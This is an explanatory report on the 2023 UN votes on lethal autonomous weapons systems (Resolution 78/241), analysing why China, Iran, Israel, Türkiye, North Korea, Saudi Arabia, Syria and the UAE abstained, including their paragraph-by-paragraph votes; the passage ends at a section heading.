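# The eight states that abstained on the first UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, 2023

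## What did the resolution say, and how did the vote go?

On 1 November 2023 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a draft resolution about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack human targets without further human action. The committee includes every UN member, handles disarmament and international security, and votes on drafts before the Assembly does. 164 states voted in favour and 5 against, according to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record, *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). Eight abstained: China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

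On 22 December the full Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 78/241, its first on the subject, and the eight states abstained again. They are not an obvious bloc, since they include both Iran and Israel. Only four of them (China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye) explained their votes to the committee.

### The weapons and the talks in Geneva

A person activates or deploys an autonomous weapon, and its sensors and software then determine where, when and against what it uses force. Human Rights Watch notes in *Killer Robots* (2024) that a few types have existed for years, but they operate only for limited periods in limited areas. The organization is concerned about newer systems that would operate without meaningful human control.

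Delegations at the November meeting disagreed about the dangers of autonomous weapons. Egypt argued that an algorithm should not have full control of a decision to kill because, even if it could determine what the law allows in war, it could never determine what is ethical. Russia held that such weapons can do some tasks better than human operators and with less risk of error. States also had no agreed definition of these weapons. They disagreed partly over the word "lethal", because the broader term "autonomous weapons systems" can include systems that do not target people. The 2023 resolution uses the term both with and without "lethal".

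Most of the diplomacy has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which covers mines and booby traps. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in May 2014, and the CCW's parties later gave the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Brazil, which chaired the group in 2022 and 2023, told the committee that it works in practice as an open working group, where states outside the treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations take an active part alongside the parties.

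Decisions under the CCW need consensus, so one state can stop a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames this rule for the lack of a substantive outcome and accuses a handful of military powers of using it to block treaty negotiations. Russia called the forum a success, telling the committee that all the key states working on the technology take part and that the group balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Russia's argument has some merit, because letting the states with the weapons block a text gives them a reason to stay at the table, and a treaty they refused to join would not bind them.

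The best-known agreement from the talks is a set of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW's parties adopted by consensus in 2019. These short political statements are not binding. They affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. In November 2023 Russia cited the principles as confirmation that the GGE is the "only and best forum", a much stronger claim than the principles make. According to Japan, the group also reached a consensus in 2023 that states must not use LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The United States counted more than 15 substantive proposals in two years, from treaty texts to working papers, but the parties had not agreed to negotiate on any of them.

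The General Assembly can adopt a resolution of this kind by majority vote, and it includes states outside the CCW. Indonesia welcomed the draft partly because it would bring those states into the discussion. The procedure is easier, but the resolution is only a recommendation and does not bind any state.

### What the text contains

Austria submitted the draft, A/C.1/78/L.56, to the General Assembly's First Committee on 11 October 2023. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, lists 42 other sponsors in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). None of the eight abstaining states is among them. The coalition describes the draft as building on a joint statement that 70 states made in the committee a year earlier.

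The final text of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) opens with nine preambular paragraphs, which set out beliefs and background but request no action. In them, the Assembly affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems. It acknowledges that new technologies hold great promise and might in some circumstances help protect civilians. It then raises humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems, and expresses particular concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons, including to non-state actors.

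The other five paragraphs of the preamble are mostly acknowledgements. The Assembly welcomes the GGE's work and notes a Human Rights Council resolution of October 2022 on new military technologies. It acknowledges four conferences held during 2023 in the Netherlands, Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago. It also recognises the contributions of the Red Cross, civil society and others, and the efforts of the UN Secretary-General.

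The four operative paragraphs contain everything that the Assembly asked for or decided:

1. The Assembly stresses that the international community urgently needs to address the concerns that autonomous weapons systems raise, in particular through the GGE, and to keep improving its understanding of the issues.
2. It requests the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on LAWS, including on how to deal with the concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force. He is to submit a substantive report to the Assembly's next annual session that reflects the full range of these views and reproduces them in an annex.
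3. It requests him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry as well, and to include them in the same annex.
4. It puts an item called "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda of the next session.

Resolution 78/241 did not ban any weapons or open treaty negotiations. It does not contain the phrase "legally binding instrument", although on 5 October the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had joined the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross in calling for a new treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots celebrated the vote but conceded that the text stops short of calling for negotiations.

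The argument was therefore largely about where the text might lead. Paragraph 1 points to the GGE, but the words "in particular" leave room for other forums, and paragraphs 2 and 4 give the General Assembly a report and an occasion to discuss it. Poland found the link to the GGE satisfactory, while Russia saw an intention to move the subject out of the CCW. The wording gives some support to both readings. Russia also complained that the draft dwelt one-sidedly on risks. This complaint is weaker because the draft has a sentence about protecting civilians, although that sentence is about new technologies in general and doesn't mention any benefit specific to autonomous weapons.

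### The two votes

The committee voted separately on eleven of the thirteen paragraphs, kept them all, and then approved the whole draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. Russia, which said it opposed any treaty or moratorium on these weapons, said the draft would undermine the GGE. India also wanted the subject to stay in the CCW. It said parallel processes would duplicate effort, and objected that the draft used concepts states had not agreed on, such as regional stability.

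A yes vote did not imply support for a treaty. The United States and Australia voted in favour but told the committee that it was not the right time to negotiate a legally binding instrument, and that they would not support a process parallel to the GGE. They saw the Secretary-General's report as a possible aid to the Geneva talks. The 164 votes in favour show wide agreement that the subject deserved a report and a debate, but indicate little about what states wanted to happen next.

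The committee's vote did not stop the CCW's parties from giving the Geneva talks a new mandate. On 17 November, between the two votes, they set aside up to 20 days of meetings over the following two years for states to work out by consensus what an instrument on these weapons might contain, according to Human Rights Watch. They left open whether the instrument would be binding.

The Assembly dealt with most of the First Committee's texts on 4 December, but Austria's draft had to wait for a report on its cost from the Fifth Committee, which handles the UN budget. According to a United Nations press summary, the Assembly postponed six drafts because of their budget implications. On 22 December, it voted 152 to 4 in favour of Austria's draft, with 11 abstentions. The record of that meeting, the UN General Assembly's *50ª sesión plenaria* (2023), lists Belarus, India, Mali and Russia as voting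 against. Niger, which had voted no in November, and Madagascar and South Sudan, which had voted yes, joined the original eight in abstaining.

Yes votes fell from 164 in November to 152 in the later vote, mostly because some states that had voted yes did not vote again. The roll call in the resolution's catalogue entry, also titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2023), records no vote for 26 of the UN's 193 members. Thirteen of them had not voted in November either, and the other 13 had voted yes. Two more states switched from yes to abstention, bringing the lost yes votes to 15. Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles added three new yes votes, so the net loss was 12.

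Poor attendance is the most likely explanation for the 13, since the vote fell on the last Friday before Christmas. Three of them (the Bahamas, Belize and Sierra Leone) had co-sponsored the draft and are unlikely to have turned against it. A fourth, Timor-Leste, later told the Secretariat that it had meant to vote yes. The totals in the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) also suggest poor attendance, because all five First Committee resolutions in the late batch lost yes votes, whatever their subject.

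| Resolution | Subject | Yes votes in committee | Yes votes in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/237 | Information and telecommunications security | 112 | 104 |
| 78/238 | Preventing an arms race in outer space | 122 | 110 |
| 78/239 | Nuclear disarmament verification | 175 | 167 |
| 78/240 | Legacy of nuclear weapons | 171 | 161 |
| 78/241 | Lethal autonomous weapons systems | 164 | 152 |

Only one of the drafts that the Assembly voted on as a whole on 4 December lost any yes votes, and it lost just one.

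### What an abstention does

Under the Assembly's rules of procedure, a member that abstains is considered not voting, so only yes and no votes count as votes cast. A draft needs a simple majority of the votes cast to pass in committee. Most decisions of the full Assembly also need a simple majority, but "important questions" need two thirds.

The eight states could not have defeated the resolution however they voted. On 1 November, 169 states voted yes or no, so the draft needed 85 yes votes and received 164. If the eight had voted no, it would have needed 89. In December, 152 of the 156 states voting yes or no were in favour, more than the 104 needed even for a two-thirds majority. In Geneva, by contrast, a single objection from a CCW party would have been enough to block it.

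An abstention and an absence have the same effect on the count, but they differ politically. A state that abstains has taken a position and is listed by name as abstaining. A state with a blank in the roll call may have been absent or may have chosen not to participate, and the roll call alone does not show which. After one of the paragraph votes in December, for example, Viet Nam informed the Secretariat that it had intended not to participate.

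A no vote counts, and it commits a government to open opposition. Abstaining lets a government withhold support without joining the opponents, and its reason can be narrow. South Africa, for example, abstained on the paragraph requesting the Secretary-General's report because it thought the report would be costly and that the CCW's parties had already made their views known. It then voted for the draft as a whole. An abstention by itself doesn't show what a state objects to or how strongly.

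Delegations put their reasons on record in short statements called explanations of vote. According to the UN General Assembly record, the Assembly's president reminded members on 22 December that a delegation should, as far as possible, explain its vote only once, either in committee or in the full Assembly, unless it votes differently in the two. None of the eight abstaining states changed its vote, so the committee meeting of 1 November is the main place to look for their reasons.

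## What reasons did China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye give?

Iran explained its abstention shortly before the committee voted, and China, Türkiye and Israel explained theirs afterwards. They were among 17 delegations that explained their votes on Austria's draft, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023), a list by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors UN disarmament meetings.

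The four states objected to the draft resolution and to what it might lead to. None argued that machines should be free to kill without human control. Türkiye said weapons outside "meaningful human control" were undesirable and conflicted with humanitarian law, and China said it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons under certain conditions.

### The choice of forum

China, Israel and Türkiye all wanted to keep the subject in the CCW. According to the UN General Assembly record, China said that new discussions in the Assembly would harm the existing process. Israel asked states not to undermine the work in Geneva by creating a parallel forum, and praised the CCW's ability to balance military and humanitarian considerations. Türkiye pointed to the technical, military and diplomatic expertise in Geneva. It appreciated amendments that gave the CCW more emphasis in the draft, but still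 saw "a risk of creating a parallel and competing process".

China, Israel and Türkiye have a stake in the CCW that their delegates did not mention. The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists all three as parties, so any of them can block a decision in Geneva, while in the General Assembly each has one vote among 193. This does not make their argument insincere, since any of the three could have prevented the new mandate that the CCW's parties gave the Geneva talks later in November, and none did. The mandate also counts against China's prediction, at least in the short run.

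The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that China recommended working through the UN at a February 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague. This is compatible with China's preference for discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW, because the CCW is a treaty concluded under UN auspices and the summit dealt with military AI as a whole. China has kept that preference, and its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's parties still called the convention a "crucial platform" for the subject.

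Iran made a different argument about the forum. It said the GGE should focus on the CCW's member states, and that broadening the group's reach was inconsistent with the standards of multilateral diplomacy. Iran was not protecting a veto, since UNODA lists it as a UN member that has not joined the CCW. Its delegate did not explain the objection further. The reason may lie in paragraph 1 of the draft, which pointed the whole international community to the GGE, where the CCW's parties make the decisions. Iran may have feared that rules from a treaty it had not joined would become a standard for everyone.

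Iran took a similar position on other weapons at the same meeting. It abstained on a text about the cluster munitions treaty partly because it had not taken part in the negotiations, and it rejected a call for all states to join the Arms Trade Treaty. If this reading is right, the amendments that Türkiye welcomed made the draft worse for Iran.

States that preferred the CCW voted in all three ways, so that preference alone cannot explain an abstention. The United States called the CCW "uniquely appropriate" for these discussions, and Australia considered it the most appropriate forum. Japan considered the GGE the most appropriate forum for making international rules, and South Korea wanted the GGE to remain the "central and unique forum". All four voted yes. India voted no, although it said much the same as Israel about the CCW's balance and about parallel processes.

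These states disagreed mainly about how the Secretary-General's report would affect the GGE. Japan, like the United States and Australia, thought it would help the GGE and hoped for "new inputs". China and Türkiye expected it to compete with the GGE. The United States, Australia and Japan also had a proposal to promote. In March 2023 they had joined Canada, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom in submitting draft articles to the GGE on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. All three recommended the articles in their explanations of vote, and a report covering every UN member offered a wider audience for them.

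Other delegations responded more directly to the argument about which forum to use. Egypt said progress in the GGE had been "quite minimal" and had produced no tangible results, and called the UN the most inclusive, equitable and effective place to develop rules. It also wanted the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body open to all members, to take up the subject. Egypt has its own reason to prefer these forums, since it signed the CCW in 1981 but has not become a party.

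Pakistan and Brazil are parties to the CCW, so they had more to lose from moving the subject elsewhere, which makes their support for a wider discussion more telling. Pakistan wanted the GGE to develop a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, but it welcomed the draft as a way to hear from the broader UN membership. It said other disarmament bodies could play a complementary role if they avoided duplication. Brazil thought the GGE might benefit from "fresher views coming from a wider audience".

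The audience would be considerably wider. According to UNODA's March 2025 list, 67 of the UN's 193 members are outside the CCW. They can speak in the GGE as observers, but Argentina noted that some states and other interested parties do not usually take part in CCW discussions. This is a good argument for collecting their views, but it does not remove the longer-term worry that a second forum might draw negotiations away from Geneva.

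### The word "lethal" and the missing definition

All four states objected to the draft's terms. China said the draft overlooked "lethal" as a key factor and so confused lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) with autonomous weapons systems, "two different concepts". Israel wanted to keep the focus on lethal systems, as the GGE had done from the beginning, arguing that a broader debate would become overcomplicated and slow. Iran complained that the draft did not clearly define even the narrower term, LAWS. Türkiye objected that the draft sometimes departed from "LAWS", the term states had agreed on by consensus, and that states still had no definition of it after years of debate.

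The resolution's text supports the objections of Iran and Türkiye, since it defines neither term, but it supports China's only in part. "Lethal" appears in the title, in the GGE's name, in the request for the Secretary-General's report and in the new agenda item. The wider term, which omits "lethal", appears five times, including in the sentences that affirm international law, express concern about an arms race and stress the need for action. China's word "overlooks" is too strong, because the report and the later debate were both meant to cover lethal systems. But a state that voted yes also endorsed several statements about a larger class of weapons.

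China had explained its insistence on lethality in a *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) for the GGE. It argued that much of the technology has civilian uses, so a broader discussion would raise more concerns and make agreement harder. It wanted to focus on autonomous platforms that carry a lethal payload. It gave reconnaissance drones as an example of harmless autonomy, because they might operate with little human help but would not use their autonomy to kill.

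The word "weapons" already excludes an unarmed reconnaissance drone, so this example adds little to the argument. Armed systems built to attack equipment are harder cases because they may also kill people inside or nearby. In its paper, China recommended distinguishing between weapons against equipment and weapons against people, but did not say how to treat a system that threatens both.

Other states had already used Austria's wider term, "autonomous weapons systems". It appeared in the draft articles from the United States and its partners, and China itself used it in 2022 when it divided weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Israel was right that the GGE's mandate concerned lethal systems, but some of the group's members were already using both terms.

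The missing definition is a more serious problem for a treaty than for a request for views. Türkiye's argument was mostly about a treaty. It said that a binding document without an agreed definition would not serve its purpose and "might be open to abuse". Austria's draft did not propose a treaty. It asked the Secretary-General to collect views, which could have helped states find the definition that Türkiye considered necessary for agreement on everything else.

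### Existing law and a possible ban

Israel and Türkiye both said that existing law was enough. Israel called humanitarian law "a sufficient legal framework for any future use of LAWS". Türkiye said that inherently indiscriminate weapons were already illegal and that international law could deal with concerns about the rest. This is an argument against a new treaty, so it does not explain why either state abstained on a resolution that did not propose one. Both could have voted yes and stated their opposition to negotiations, as the United States and Australia did.

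China's position was formally more ambitious. It supported negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", after states had reached a common understanding on matters such as the characteristics of LAWS. Its 2022 working paper shows how little such a ban might cover. An "unacceptable" weapon, in China's account, has at least these five characteristics:

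1. Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls any part of the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

China proposed that states consider banning weapons with all five characteristics, through a protocol modelled on the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. The ban would not cover a weapon that chose and killed people by itself if an operator could switch it off or if it did not learn. The fourth characteristic, killing regardless of target, narrows the ban further to weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, which humanitarian law already forbids using. China's proposed treaty might therefore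 add little to the existing law that Israel and Türkiye considered sufficient.

The paper classed weapons as "acceptable" if they always remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. States would choose their own measures to regulate these weapons. Some weapons fit neither category. For example, a weapon that nobody could stop would not be acceptable, but if it could not learn, it would not meet all five conditions for a ban.

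Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden suggested a simpler test in 2022. They wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. This test does not depend on whether a weapon learns or attacks indiscriminately. All seven states voted for Austria's draft.

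An online forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, describes China's definition as an extremely high threshold for legal regulation. Chinese delegates interviewed for the post rejected the word "narrow" because they expected technical progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may be right about the technology, but their answer addresses only the autonomy condition, and the definition is narrow mainly because a weapon must also meet four other conditions.

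### Human rights, the Hague summit and civilian technology

Iran also objected to the draft's treatment of human rights. It said it supported human rights in principle, but that each subject belonged in its own specialised forum and the First Committee was the wrong one for human rights. The paragraph it objected to only noted a resolution that the Human Rights Council had adopted by consensus. Iran took the same position on all First Committee documents, so the objection reveals little about its view of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, argued that the Assembly could give more attention to human rights law and other matters that the earlier discussions had overlooked.

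Iran also objected to the paragraph that acknowledged four conferences held in 2023. It would not support a reference to an event that "intentionally excludes certain member States", but did not name the event. The best match is the February summit in The Hague. *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) describes a two-day meeting, co-hosted by South Korea, with some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to a Reuters report, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Lincoln Daily News, 2023).

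Iran did not say whether the organisers had excluded it too. It complained separately that regional events had no place in a global document. That would cover the conferences in Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago, which the draft called regional, so the complaint about exclusion more likely referred to The Hague. It could also have referred to the remaining conference, in Luxembourg, but Russia's exclusion from The Hague was deliberate and public.

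Türkiye was more concerned about civilian technology. It did not want arms control to hamper access to artificial intelligence, sensors, robotics, computer vision and the Internet of Things, which it said could serve both civilian and military purposes. China had similarly warned in its 2022 working paper that general prohibitions might limit peaceful uses. Austria's draft did not restrict any technology, so this concern again applies better to a future treaty.

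Türkiye proposed a step-by-step approach in which states would start from the 11 guiding principles of 2019 and give priority to a code of conduct and confidence-building measures, which help governments trust one another's intentions. Agreeing on a working definition would then make the other questions easier. Israel also asked for a "prudent and measured" approach, since the technology was still changing and expectations of it could shift. Brazil said at the same meeting that some states instead wanted a more direct route to a treaty because they believed innovation would outpace diplomacy.

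### The military-interest explanation

Human Rights Watch suggested a motive that none of the four states gave. Among the states that voted no or abstained in December, it singled out India and the four abstaining states that explained their votes (China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye) as heavy investors in military AI and related technologies for autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea. It did not name any weapons or say outright that the investment caused the votes.

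Some evidence supports the suggestion. *China's position on autonomous weapons* says that military drones with autonomous targeting already exist, that Türkiye has probably used one, and that Israel has also been developing the technology. In its own working paper, China described LAWS as a possible "tool to maintain national security" and warned that broad prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence. Israel spoke of the technology's opportunities as well as its challenges. Iran said nothing comparable in its explanation, but at the same meeting it defended the military use of landmines by countries with long land borders, so it was willing to cite defence needs openly when it considered them relevant.

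Two delegations that voted yes described the motive without naming a country. Egypt blamed the lack of progress in Geneva on states that believed they could maintain "absolute dominance" and therefore resisted rules. Brazil said states hoping to develop these capabilities wanted to understand the possibilities before accepting restrictions.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that the United States voted yes, although the Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News says that it and other powerful countries were reluctant to accept legal limits on military AI for fear of a disadvantage against rivals. South Korea also voted yes. At the same meeting, it cited the security situation on the Korean peninsula to explain why it remained outside the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but on autonomous weapons it asked only for a balanced view of benefits and risks and for no "arbitrary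 deadline".

A yes vote committed such states to little, because the resolution was not binding and they could put their opposition to a treaty or a parallel process on record. Military interest therefore explains resistance to a treaty better than it explains an abstention on this text. States with similar interests also responded differently to the non-binding call to action at The Hague. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states that agreed to it, including China and the United States, whereas Israel attended the summit but did not sign.

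## What do the votes on single paragraphs show about all eight?

The separate votes on eleven paragraphs of Austria's draft let a state show which parts it accepted, even if it never explained its votes. China, North Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) each varied its vote from paragraph to paragraph. Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye abstained on all eleven.

The table follows the roll calls in the UN General Assembly record of 1 November 2023. The last column gives the yes votes, no votes and abstentions of all states.

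| Paragraph | Subject | China | North Korea | UAE | Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye | All states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | International law applies, including human rights law | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | 148–1–12 |
| Preambular 3 | Challenges raised by new military technology, including AI | Yes | No vote recorded | Abstain | Abstain | 151–0–11 |
| Preambular 4 | Arms race, lower threshold for conflict, proliferation | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | 149–1–13 |
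| Preambular 6 | Human Rights Council resolution | Abstain | No | Yes | Abstain | 148–5–8 |
| Preambular 7 | Four conferences held in 2023 | Abstain | No | Abstain | Abstain | 147–4–11 |
| Preambular 8 | Contributions of the Red Cross, civil society and others | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | 152–0–12 |
| Preambular 9 | Efforts of the Secretary-General | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | 152–0–13 |
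| Operative 1 | Urgent need to address concerns, in particular through the GGE | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | 154–0–12 |
| Operative 2 | Request for states' views and a report | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | 150–0–16 |
| Operative 3 | Request for the views of organisations, scientists and industry | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | 152–3–9 |
| Operative 4 | Agenda item for the next session | Abstain | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | 154–3–9 |
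| Whole draft | | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | 164–5–8 |

The eight states repeated this pattern exactly when the full Assembly voted on the paragraphs in December, according to the UN General Assembly record. They had seven weeks between the two votes to correct a mistake or receive new instructions, so the votes are very probably deliberate, even though some look odd.

Nobody asked for a separate vote on preambular paragraphs 2 and 5 of the UN General Assembly resolution. The first recognises the promise of new technologies and the second welcomes the GGE's work, so critics of the draft had little reason to contest either. None of the other eleven paragraphs says that humans must control the use of force. Operative paragraph 2 mentions "the role of humans in the use of force", but only as a subject on which states could send their views. The votes therefore don't show whether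 any of the eight would accept a rule requiring human control.

### The five states that abstained on every paragraph

When a state abstains on every paragraph, its votes show little about its view of any one of them. Iran's delegate specifically criticized preambular paragraphs 6 and 7 and did not mention preambular paragraph 9, but Iran abstained on all three, so its votes alone do not distinguish its main objections from its minor ones.

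Iran and Israel were more selective on other subjects. At the same meeting, Iran abstained on one paragraph of a text on managing ammunition but voted for the text as a whole, and Israel did the same with a text on the Arms Trade Treaty. On autonomous weapons, Iran, Israel and Türkiye withheld support from every paragraph. Türkiye's delegate said the country had abstained on the draft and its paragraphs because the final version did not fully address Türkiye's concerns. All three states seem to have treated Austria's draft as a package, although only Türkiye came close to saying so.

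Saudi Arabia and Syria were the only states to abstain in all 21 recorded votes the committee held at that meeting. The votes were on seven drafts about conventional weapons, with subjects including landmines, cluster munitions, small arms and the arms trade. The two states' abstentions on autonomous weapons may therefore reflect general reservations about conventional arms control rather than anything particular to Austria's text. Any such reservations had limits, since both states let the committee adopt three other texts without a vote, including one on the CCW.

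Identical votes are also poor evidence of a common motive. Syria and Israel voted alike on every paragraph of the draft, even though Syria's delegate accused Israel at the same meeting of pursuing "an aggressive arms policy".

### China's one yes vote

China's votes are easier to match to its two stated objections, to the forum and to the missing word "lethal". Five of the ten paragraphs on which China abstained (preambular 1, 4, 8 and 9, and operative 1) use the wider term without "lethal". Operative paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 create the Assembly's report and debate.

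Preambular paragraph 3, the only one China supported, expresses concern about new military technologies, including "artificial intelligence and autonomy in weapons systems", without naming autonomous weapons as a category. China could accept it without dropping its objections to the terminology or the forum. Israel and Türkiye had raised the same two objections and could have voted yes on this paragraph too. Even India, which voted against the whole draft, supported it.

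China's two objections do not obviously cover preambular paragraphs 6 and 7. Paragraph 7 acknowledges the February summit in The Hague, where China had joined the call to action, but China still abstained. China may have seen the Human Rights Council and the conferences as further rivals to the CCW, which would fit its argument about the forum, but its delegate did not say this.

### Why Israel and Türkiye did not affirm international law

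Israel and Türkiye both told the committee that humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, yet both abstained on preambular paragraph 1, which affirms that it applies. Unlike their statements, the paragraph names human rights law alongside humanitarian law and the UN Charter, and it refers to autonomous weapons systems without the word "lethal". These differences might explain the abstentions.

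The missing word is the better-supported explanation, because both delegations complained about the draft's terminology and neither mentioned human rights. But other states' votes show that human rights law could also have been a problem. Russia also abstained on the paragraph, although it said that humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons, and its delegate objected to an "undue focus" on human rights and ethics.

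India was the only state to vote against preambular paragraph 1. Its delegate objected to broadening the subject beyond lethal weapons, but India only abstained on preambular paragraphs 8 and 9 and operative paragraph 1, which use the same broad term. It also voted against preambular paragraph 6, about the Human Rights Council. Human rights may therefore have mattered more to India than its explanation suggests.

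Neither difference explains why Israel and Türkiye also abstained on preambular 3, which does not mention human rights law or use the disputed term. The simplest explanation is that they had decided not to endorse any part of the text, including the paragraph on international law. This is an inference, but it does not assume an objection they never stated. It also avoids misreading their votes as doubt about humanitarian law, which both had affirmed aloud.

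Israel and Türkiye could have voted for preambular 1 and stated their own understanding of it, as Poland did. Poland praised the paragraph's affirmation of international law, naming humanitarian law and the UN Charter but leaving out human rights law.

### North Korea's two no votes

North Korea was the only one of the eight to vote against any paragraph. It opposed preambular paragraph 6, on the Human Rights Council's resolution, and preambular paragraph 7, on the conferences. Three states outside the eight, Belarus, Mali and Russia, also voted against both.

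North Korea had an obvious reason to oppose paragraph 7, which credits South Korea by name as co-organiser of the summit in The Hague, but it did not state this reason. Another possible reason is that the organisers had excluded Russia, which also opposed the paragraph. North Korea's objection to paragraph 6 seems to have been more to the Council than to human rights law, because it only abstained on preambular 1, which says that this law applies. Russia made the same distinction.

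Russia also voted against operative paragraphs 3 and 4 and against the whole draft, while North Korea abstained on all three. North Korea was more hostile than the other seven abstainers to parts of the preamble, but no more hostile than China or Iran to the requests and decisions that followed.

North Korea probably chose not to vote on preambular paragraph 3. It has no recorded vote on that paragraph either in committee or in December, though it voted on the ten others both times. A single missing vote would mean little, since North Korea also has no recorded vote on five other questions the committee decided at the same meeting. Perhaps it wanted to avoid either supporting the paragraph or abstaining on it, but the roll calls don't show why.

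### Why the United Arab Emirates abstained on the whole

The UAE voted for all four operative paragraphs, which contain everything the resolution requested or decided. It also accepted that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. No other state that abstained on the whole draft or voted against it supported any operative paragraph.

The UAE voted twice for each of operative paragraphs 2 to 4, which brought the subject into the General Assembly. Its abstention on the resolution as a whole is therefore hard to explain by the fear of a competing forum that China, Israel and Türkiye expressed.

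The UAE's reservations concerned three preambular paragraphs, two of which, 3 and 4, describe dangers. It had none about operative paragraph 1, which stresses the "challenges and concerns" that autonomous weapons raise, or operative paragraph 2, which lists the same humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives as preambular paragraph 3. So it cannot have objected to every mention of danger. But preambular paragraph 3 extends the concern to new military technology in general, including AI, and preambular paragraph 4 names particular consequences, such as an arms race. The UAE may have been willing to discuss the risks without endorsing such a broad concern or such specific warnings.

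Poland's votes lend this some support. Poland abstained on the same two paragraphs, 3 and 4, which contain only the challenges, and its delegate said that the GGE should identify opportunities as well. Poland's votes don't help explain the UAE's third abstention, on preambular 7, which only acknowledges the conferences, because Poland supported that paragraph.

Objections to three paragraphs did not oblige the UAE to abstain on the whole. Seven states abstained on between one and three paragraphs and then voted for the draft:

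| State | Paragraphs on which it abstained |
|---|---|
| Congo | Preambular 1, operative 2 |
| Cuba | Preambular 7 |
| Lesotho | Operative 2 |
| Namibia | Operative 2 |
| Nicaragua | Preambular 6 and 7 |
| Poland | Preambular 3, 4 and 9 |
| South Africa | Operative 2 |

The UAE had itself done this earlier in the meeting, when it abstained on a paragraph of the ammunition text and then approved the whole text.

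Something else must have decided the UAE's vote on autonomous weapons. The UAE may have considered its three objections unusually serious, wished to avoid association with a campaign for a treaty, or taken account of how partners such as Saudi Arabia were voting. Nothing in the record makes any of these more likely than the others. An accident is unlikely, because the UAE repeated the same combination of votes in December and, unlike several other delegations, did not tell the Secretariat that it had meant to vote differently.

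### The four states that gave no reason

North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the UAE did not explain their abstentions, which was not unusual even among the states that withheld support. Of the 177 states that voted on the whole draft in committee, 17 explained their votes, and 11 of those had voted yes. Among the 13 states that voted no or abstained, 6 gave reasons and 7 did not. The other three that gave no reasons were Belarus, Mali and Niger, which voted no.

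Saudi Arabia and Syria did speak on other drafts. Saudi Arabia spoke about the ammunition text, on which it had abstained. Its delegate called ammunition management a matter of national security and stressed that the new international framework on it was voluntary and did not bind the kingdom. This is indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. If a voluntary framework did not win Saudi Arabia's vote, the fact that Austria's draft was non-binding would not have been enough either.

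Syria commented on the same text and on the Arms Trade Treaty. It had reservations about terms with "binding legal connotations" and about mechanisms taken from treaties that are not universal. It also said that arms control measures must be adopted by consensus or fail. Austria's draft went to a vote despite open opposition, so an abstention would be consistent with that principle. But Syria did not itself apply the principle to autonomous weapons, and it abstained on so many other texts that it is risky to infer a specific objection from these remarks.

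North Korea and the UAE did not speak at the meeting. North Korea explained its votes on three nuclear drafts that autumn, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of explanations, so it was willing to defend its position on the subject that concerned it most. In the list's entries for the first 52 drafts, the UAE appears only as a member of the Arab Group, for which Jordan spoke on small arms and on ammunition. The UAE's silence on autonomous weapons may simply have been its usual practice.

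The December meeting added nothing to this, because no delegation explained its position after the Assembly voted on the draft. The president went straight on to close the agenda item.

### No common Arab or Gulf vote

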